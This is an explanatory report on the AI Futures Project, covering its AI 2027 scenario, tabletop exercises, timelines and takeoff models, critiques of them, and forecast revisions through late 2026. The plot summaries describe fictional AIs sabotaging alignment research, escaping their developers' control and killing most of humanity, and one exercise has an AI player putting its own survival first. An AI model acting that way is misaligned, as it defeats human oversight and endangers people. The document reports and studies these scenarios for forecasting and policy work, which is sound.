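# The AI Futures Project: AI 2027, its forecasts and its policy proposals

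## Who runs the AI Futures Project and how it makes scenarios

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and recommends policies to prepare for it. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and reach superhuman ability within about a year. In July 2026 it published a second scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which illustrates what the group wants the US government to do. It also maintains an interactive model of AI progress and has revised its forecasts repeatedly.

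Like most forecasters, Kokotajlo and colleagues put probabilities on narrow questions, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date, but they are better known for their scenario forecasts. These are dated, step-by-step stories of one possible future, detailed enough to check against events.

### Origins, staff and money

Kokotajlo was writing such stories before he joined OpenAI. In June 2021 he invited people to write plausible future histories of AI and then attack the weak points in each other's drafts, with questions such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" (*Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo 2021). His own contribution, *What 2026 looks like*, covered the years 2022 to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he worked there on scenario planning. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the job limited what Kokotajlo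 could say in public, and the promised sequel did not appear.

He resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an online assessment of the scenario. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing put his equity at risk.

Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo founded the new organization in 2024 or 2025. Its first tax return, in the copy held by the nonprofit filings database Siviq, lists 2024 as the year of formation but gives no month. The group was then called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Work on AI 2027 had begun before that. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, told Filan in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo.

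The staff page lists seven people. Lifland and Thomas Larsen are the research leads. Lifland specializes in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks second all-time in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting tournament. Larsen, lead author of AI 2040, previously founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean studies the production and use of AI chips, and Brendan Halstead works with Lifland on the forecasting model. Lauren Mangla is managing director, and Nicole Sanna is chief of staff. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer when AI 2027 came out, is no longer on the list. Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more readable, was a volunteer.

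The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, and from one major individual donor whom the group does not name. In 2024 the group took in $760,281, nearly all of it from contributions, and spent $226,188.

### What the group forecasts

The group uses the terms *timelines* and *takeoff* throughout its publications. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, and the term also covers how fast that period passes. A person can have long timelines and still expect a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

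The group marks the way with milestones, and defines several of them by what a company would give up to keep its AI.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding milestone in the original AI 2027 models, somewhat stronger than the automated coder |
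| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would choose this AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group relies on AI systems' *time horizons* to judge how far away the coding milestones are. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

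Coding comes first in the table because of a feedback loop in AI research. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on expensive chips and decides what to try next. AI that does some of this work shortens the cycle. The better AI that results can do more of the work, which shortens the cycle again.

Faster coding does not speed up overall progress by the same factor, so the group distinguishes two quantities. *Coding uplift* is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. *AI-attributable acceleration* is how many times faster overall AI progress is because AI helps with the research. Suppose that coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the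 experiments and the thinking would still take as long.

To go further, AI has to improve the rest of the cycle. Much depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them, because a company with better taste learns more from the same chips. The gains show up in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half the computing for the same result counts as a doubling. Progress accelerates if AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find; otherwise, the feedback loop weakens. Much of the argument over AI 2027 is about which will happen.

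Readers of the group's forecasts also need to distinguish the median from the mode. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely date. If a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape because the event can't happen in the past but might be decades away. Alexander wrote that by the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI progress had moved from 2027 to 2028, while 2027 remained the mode. The rest of the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s.

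### Writing the future one period at a time

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay describes a method of writing a history of the next year, assuming that it happened, then writing the year after, and so on. The method works forwards so that the ending doesn't dictate the events, whereas most stories work backwards from an ending the author has in mind. The AI 2027 team used the same method, and when they reached the end, they started again from the beginning. Hundreds of people reviewed the text along the way.

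Lifland also helped run a workshop on the method in early 2024, which *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes. Each participant wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. Among other things, they discussed how their own median date for superintelligence would change if a colleague's story came true up to a given stage. Their answers express a story's implications as numbers and show which early events would be evidence for the later ones.

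In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo defended scenario writing to Collier (2026) as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Writing out a scenario can show that a possibility that sounded absurd consists of steps that each make sense, or that one that sounded reasonable has plot holes the writer cannot fix. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may also find, when they compare stories, that they meant different things by those terms. Writing in detail raises new questions too. Kokotajlo said he did not wonder what chatbots would come to say about their own feelings until he reached that part of the 2021 story.

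The price is probability. A story is true only if every part of it is, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones happened:

P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of about 11%. Real steps are often much less likely than that. AI 2027 had to give its fictional AI a specific set of goals, and Lifland put the chance of that choice being right at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, rather than one that was literally true, and tried to keep the large matters (dates, misalignment, the role of government) as close as possible to what they thought most likely.

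A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step leaves out extraordinary events, a subtler problem that Lifland also raised with Filan. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thought that AI 2027 probably had too few such shocks, while conceding that each one added would have given critics an easy target.

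A long story is also hard to change. Lifland said that moving the events of AI 2027 to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, which is part of why the title kept its year after the lead author's median had moved. The numerical forecasts are a better guide to the group's view of dates, but most people read the story. Lifland said the format makes the prospect feel "more pressing or real". That helps it get attention, but it also calls for caution, because adding vivid details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true.

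### How the 2021 essay held up

Much of the group's reputation comes from *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted a boom in chatbots and a fight between the United States and China over chips, although he expected the export controls in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, he wrote that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on running them for longer before they answered, in "bureaucracies" where one AI calls on another and checks its work. That is a fair description of the reasoning models and agents that followed. He predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

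Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into a few ideological territories, each with its own software, including a "Christian Coalition" set of services built by Mormons. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this overall, though he was uncertain about the true size of the effect. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He was right about agents, but partly for the wrong reason. He thought companies would make them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but the companies used coding, mathematics and web research problems.

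*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives the fullest count, grading 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its year-by-year figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 right for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims did better than claims about society. The count is rough, because the grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. Even so, more than half right is a very good result for a story that its author expected to diverge quickly from reality.

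The 2021 essay's success earns AI 2027 some credit, but the later scenario is a harder test. Kokotajlo made this point in reply to Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong. He said that the 2021 essay extended fairly ordinary growth in AI abilities, while AI 2027 does so for about two years and then describes an unprecedented explosion. He had drafted a 2027 chapter in 2021 that included an AI takeover, but he found that part difficult and confusing to write and left it unfinished. The successful essay therefore covers only the years before takeoff. Kokotajlo also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay was about right when it appeared. If so, much of his advantage came from listening to a small field that few others followed, and that advantage has shrunk now that so many people follow it.

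### The tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project tests its ideas about how people would react through tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as governments, companies and AIs. Its game lasts about four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance offered a session of the game, titled *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. In that session, some players act for the US government or for China, and others play the managers and safety staff of a leading AI company, the media and the general public, or the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of simulated time. Players do what their character would realistically do. A facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain.

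The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. Dice rolls at the start decided the AI's values. Adler's character was not evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Its abilities grew with each round, which exposed a limit of the format, since a human player can only guess what a superintelligence would do. Adler thought his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

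The game originally opened at the point in the scenario, April 2027, when a US company has a superhuman coder and China has a stolen copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments would consider extreme moves, and the group wanted to see which ones. The Montréal version opens in January 2028, with an AI that can work like a remote employee.

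The group reports having run the game more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. According to its summary, most games end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. In some games China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to world war. The AI turns out aligned in some and misaligned in others. The summary includes no counts of these outcomes and no records of individual games. Counts would be weak evidence about the real world, because the game assumes fast progress from the start and dice rolls partly determine the AI's values. But the exercises can show where a plan fails once someone with different interests responds to it.

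More than a dozen exercises, involving hundreds of different people, informed AI 2027, although the group credits them only in general terms and does not link specific plot events to specific games. The group has since used the exercises to test policies as well. The humans won easily in one session where the US government led an international agreement to pause AI. In another, China sought the pause but had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily. Outside groups can request the materials and run the game themselves. The team has also advertised for a developer to build an online version. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a game in which language models would play the other characters and no facilitator would be needed, with the eventual aim of reaching millions of people.

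## AI 2027: the scenario, its models and the dispute over them

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, as a story with two endings and a set of research supplements. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Most of the later events follow from OpenBrain's decision to train its models mainly to speed up AI research. It makes this choice because a company that automates its own research can increase its lead over its rivals.

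### The plot

The agents of 2025 are unreliable and expensive, but companies find uses for them, especially in coding. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple tasks with many steps, so its users have to manage it closely. In January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's.

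Export controls on chips have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, trails OpenBrain by about six months. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to pool the country's researchers and chips in one project. Its intelligence agencies prepare to steal the *weights* of an OpenBrain model, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they must choose between stealing a weaker model now and waiting for a better one. They steal the weights in 2027, when OpenBrain is close to automating coding. The theft keeps China only a few months behind, so any pause at OpenBrain could let China take the lead.

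OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. Each generation of AI does more of the work to build the next, and each drifts further from the goals its developers intended. Lifland told Filan that the early models merely act against human wishes at times, while the later ones have different goals of their own. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, the effort to keep its goals in line with human ones, but the company continues. An employee resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of government and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

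In the race ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AIs. The AIs now do all the research, so they can give the next generation their own goals. They reach superintelligence in December 2027 and spread through the company and the government, mainly because they are so capable. In 2028 they start an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots. Neither the United States nor China dares to keep its AI out of this expansion while the other goes ahead. The two countries then agree to end the race by moving to new chips that will run only an AI loyal to both sides. But the AIs on both sides are misaligned, so the new one serves their goals rather than either country's. By 2030 humans may still formally approve decisions, but the AIs control everything that matters. They kill almost everyone with a biological weapon once they are sure they can survive without people.

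In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. It switches to a safer way of building AI, but its lead gives it only a few months to test the result. The new AIs turn out to be aligned, though nobody has had time to become confident of this. The United States and China again make a deal, but this time only China's AI is misaligned. Humans survive, and a small Oversight Committee holds extraordinary power. The forum post *AI 202X* reproduces a passage in which the committee debates whether the AI should serve all humans or just Americans, and whether anything should restrain the committee itself. The team says it does not endorse many of the actions in this ending.

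Lifland told Filan that the team wrote the second ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic, so the good ending depends on luck as well as the right vote.

Both endings also give OpenBrain a large lead over its American rivals. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), instead puts two competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several real companies were contending for the lead by early 2026.

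### The timelines forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) make the case that a superhuman coder will arrive early. By their strict definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They estimate the arrival date in two ways.

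The first method extends the trend in time horizons that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months seen since 2019 and the 3.5 months seen since 2024. They also guessed what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time. Lifland chose ten years, partly because real work is messier than METR's tests, and gave an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years.

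The forecast depends as much on the shape of the trend as on its starting point. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowing trend. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, which would take about six years at a constant 4.5 months each, or about three years on the accelerating curve. Both figures are shorter in the simulation because it assumes that AI will speed up the research along the way.

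Lifland puts more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters first estimated when AI would score as well as the best human could in eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. A curve fitted to past scores gave 2026, and they adjusted that date by judgment. They then estimated how much more progress an AI would need before it could do the real job. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

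| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

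The third column gives the estimates of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Their medians add up to about 75 months, against 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. The largest disagreement is over work without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times, so the agents might struggle where no score exists. FutureSearch also expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. It adopted the AI 2027 team's method, which it praised in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, so its forecast is an independent check on the estimates but not on the method.

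The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were:

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row includes factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so every median fell after the year in the title, which was the mode (the most likely single year). *Comments on AI 2027* called the name very odd because, by the forecasters' own numbers, the warning would probably look false just before people needed it. The first footnote on the website did mention the later medians, but far more people see a title than a footnote. In November 2025 the team added a clarification to the front page.

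Lifland told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The team did not generate the story from the model, although Lifland said the takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones.

### The takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimate how long the remaining steps would take with no increase in training compute. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need on their own, then run a simulation in which AI speeds up the work by a growing factor. The factor applies only to algorithmic progress. At 5×, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

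| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median forecast | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

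The superintelligent AI researcher is an extra milestone between two of the group's usual ones. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median researcher at a top AI company.

To get the 5×, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding became about 100 times faster and asked how a company would use the extra speed. The company could give one team all the chips for a while (1.5× to 3×), run smaller experiments (1.2× to 2×), lose fewer experiments to bugs (1.2× to 2×) and test more things at once (1.1× to 1.5×). After a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product was 5.8×, which they rounded down to 5×.

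The same approach gave 417× for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too high and used surveys instead. Researchers sped up 30 times would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own thinking. A small poll suggested that this would cut their progress to about 22% of the full rate, leaving roughly 7×. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduced the result to 26× for lack of diversity. A separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies led to 24× after similar adjustments.

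The two highest figures are based on even less evidence. Eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. Their median answer was 6.25×, of which research taste accounted for 3.25×. Two jumps of 3.25× multiply progress by about ten, which turns 25× into 250×. A further factor of eight, which Kokotajlo and Lifland chose by analogy, gives 2,000×. The agreement between the 24× and 26× estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same 2.5× from the survey of friends.

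The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Much of that uncertainty comes from one quantity, *r*, the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The feedback loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model influenced theirs, first estimated 2 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch thought it was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data.

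Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mainly measures how much more efficiently developers can reach an old level of performance, and so misses the value of reaching new ones. They suggest that a chess champion who studied for a billion years would still lose to the best computer program. This is a fair reason to raise the estimate, but it doesn't show by how much.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection that slow experiments will limit the pace of research by arguing that an AI with better research taste will choose more valuable experiments. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* examines what a 2,500× speed-up would require. The AI might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. These factors multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

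### The critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The main target was the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% chance. If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for endlessly many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. With T at 4.5 months, that happens 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028, even if AI gives no help with research. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI that could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The wait does depend heavily on the percentage, falling from 56 months at 8% per doubling to 30 months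 at 15%.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve. It argues that an infinite horizon means only that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that humans can do. If AI ever becomes better than people at every length of task, its horizon has to reach infinity after a finite amount of progress, which steady doubling can never achieve. The response adds that long tasks share skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some of these tasks should improve at many. To the objection about nanoseconds, it replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doubling gets easier as AI gets more capable.

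These are good reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they do not show that it starts at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland tested the rate against his own sense of how hard different coding projects are. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last at horizons between hours and weeks, and about 30% shorter between weeks and years. By those estimates, the curve rises too fast at short horizons, but he still concluded that the accelerating case had deserved more than 45%.

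titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, and it did not. It implied that AI had made research slower a few years earlier than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code raised the speed-up from about 1.1× in 2025 to 8.5× at the superhuman coder. Halfway through, the speed-up should have been 1.87×, but the code produced 3.06×. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months.

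The AI Futures Project conceded several other points:

- One of its arguments for acceleration, in a footnote, was wrong.
- It had not made clear that forecasters adjusted the RE-Bench curve by intuition.
- A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. It was a simplified curve with a bug of its own.

The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Johnson's suggestions had already led Lifland to revise the time-horizon model in May 2025, which moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. The remaining fixes moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

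A shift of 27 months is large for a forecast that originally put the event only 28 months away. It undermined the group's overall view less, because Lifland's all-things-considered median was already 2030. In December 2025, the group released a successor model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

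titotal and the group also have a more basic disagreement about what such models are for. titotal showed that several different curves fit the past data and lead to very different dates, and argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. The group agreed about the curves but replied that people cannot avoid relying on some view of the future. It argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school assumes something about AI either way, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. This is a reasonable defense of building the model but a weaker defense of how the team presented it. In late 2025 the group added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

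### The objection from slow adoption

A different criticism concerns how quickly technical progress changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

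This objection mostly doesn't apply to the events of 2027. In the scenario, the takeoff happens inside one company, whose staff already work with the AI and whose managers want to automate research. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to change without delaying it. When Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from wide use across the economy, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a similar answer. They said this may be true eventually, but companies will automate AI research early because they have the incentive and the data, and because the work is mostly mental.

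The objection is stronger from 2028 onwards, when the race ending requires that governments hand over wide authority to AI and that robots transform industry within about two years. AI 2027 attributes this speed to rivalry, since a country that holds back expects to lose to one that does not. Rivalry can speed up adoption, but in the scenario the Pentagon is still struggling to integrate OpenBrain's models in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and slow procurement. Those obstacles would have to be overcome very quickly for the race ending to occur on schedule.

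Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In the timelines forecast, Lifland estimated that AI would need six months to overcome much the same problem, working without tests or clear instructions, while FutureSearch estimated 18. Lifland acknowledged at the time that progress on easily checked tasks had kept surprising him, but that the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. If closing that gap takes years, both the superhuman coder and the takeoff will arrive late, even if OpenBrain is eager to use the coder.

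## How the forecasts moved between 2025 and late 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 models with a single new one, the AI Futures Model, and its forecast dates moved later by years. The dates have since moved earlier three times. The changes in April and August 2026 came from better coding agents and new ways of measuring them. The change in November was much larger and came mostly from one report on research inside Anthropic.

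### The AI Futures Model

The model simulates the growth of effective compute and works out when AI will pass each milestone. It has three stages, which differ in the share of the research that AI can do.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The original version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the amount of effective compute at which an automated coder will appear. Before that point, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve, and the extra coding labor speeds up research somewhat.

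In the second stage, AI catches up with human researchers in research taste. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers get about four times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher, so taste matters a great deal in the model. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

The third stage is the feedback loop, which leads quickly to superintelligence if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, and otherwise fades. The model leaves out any speed-up in chip design and manufacturing, so it may understate how fast this stage goes.

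Most of the delay relative to the 2025 model came from the first stage. The old model assumed that AI would speed up research a good deal before it could replace human coders, and the new one assumes much less of this early speedup. titotal had found a bug in this part of the old model. Growth in compute and in the human workforce also slows in later years of the simulation, which further delays the late milestones. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (AC) was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2025 Lifland had expected the superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone, in 2030. One of the forecasters said the model conflicted with a more intuitive sense of where things were headed, and went mostly with the model.

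The two forecasters differed partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo's median was three years of human working time, and Lifland's was about 125 years. They estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. At that steady rate, going from three years to 125 would take about two and a half years, close to the gap between their median forecast dates. One reader, a physicist, objected that an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, since no engineer does more than that in a career, and that the trend need not accelerate. The group replied that this was a reasonable view and that users could enter it in the model.

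### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

The table gives the medians for each milestone separately.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later | Later |
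| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to coding agents. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements with a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier.

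By August the group wanted a measure that depended less on such guesses. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the preferred method extrapolates coding uplift instead. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the speed that AI adds, and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were:

- a current uplift of 2x, so the added speed is 1;
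- a doubling of the added speed every 5 months;
- an uplift of 20x for an automated coder, so the added speed has to reach 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was half a year earlier, partly because doublings in the full model speed up as AI gets close to automating all coding.

The current uplift is the least well supported of the three inputs. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported about 4x in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting at 1.2x moves the forecast for the automated coder to about May 2029, and starting at 4x moves it to about September 2027. The doubling time also came partly from the staff surveys, in which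 uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means the added speed doubled every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time because an unusually capable model had inflated the latest result and because researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

The group added a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and found that all three gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The agreement offers some reassurance, but the same person chose the inputs each time. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Their 80% ranges for the automated coder also remained very wide, from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

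Since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before then, the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and similar delays, but some of the forecasters assumed no such delays. The earlier and later forecasts are therefore not fully comparable, and the later ones are not predictions of what will happen if governments step in.

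### How closely events followed AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario for each measurable prediction. In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

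Some grades depend on what counts as the prediction. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the team had shared. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the overall result to 75%.

By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they used. They also saw no sign that the Chinese government had pooled the country's researchers and chips, as it does in the story. They were roughly right that Chinese models would trail by about six months.

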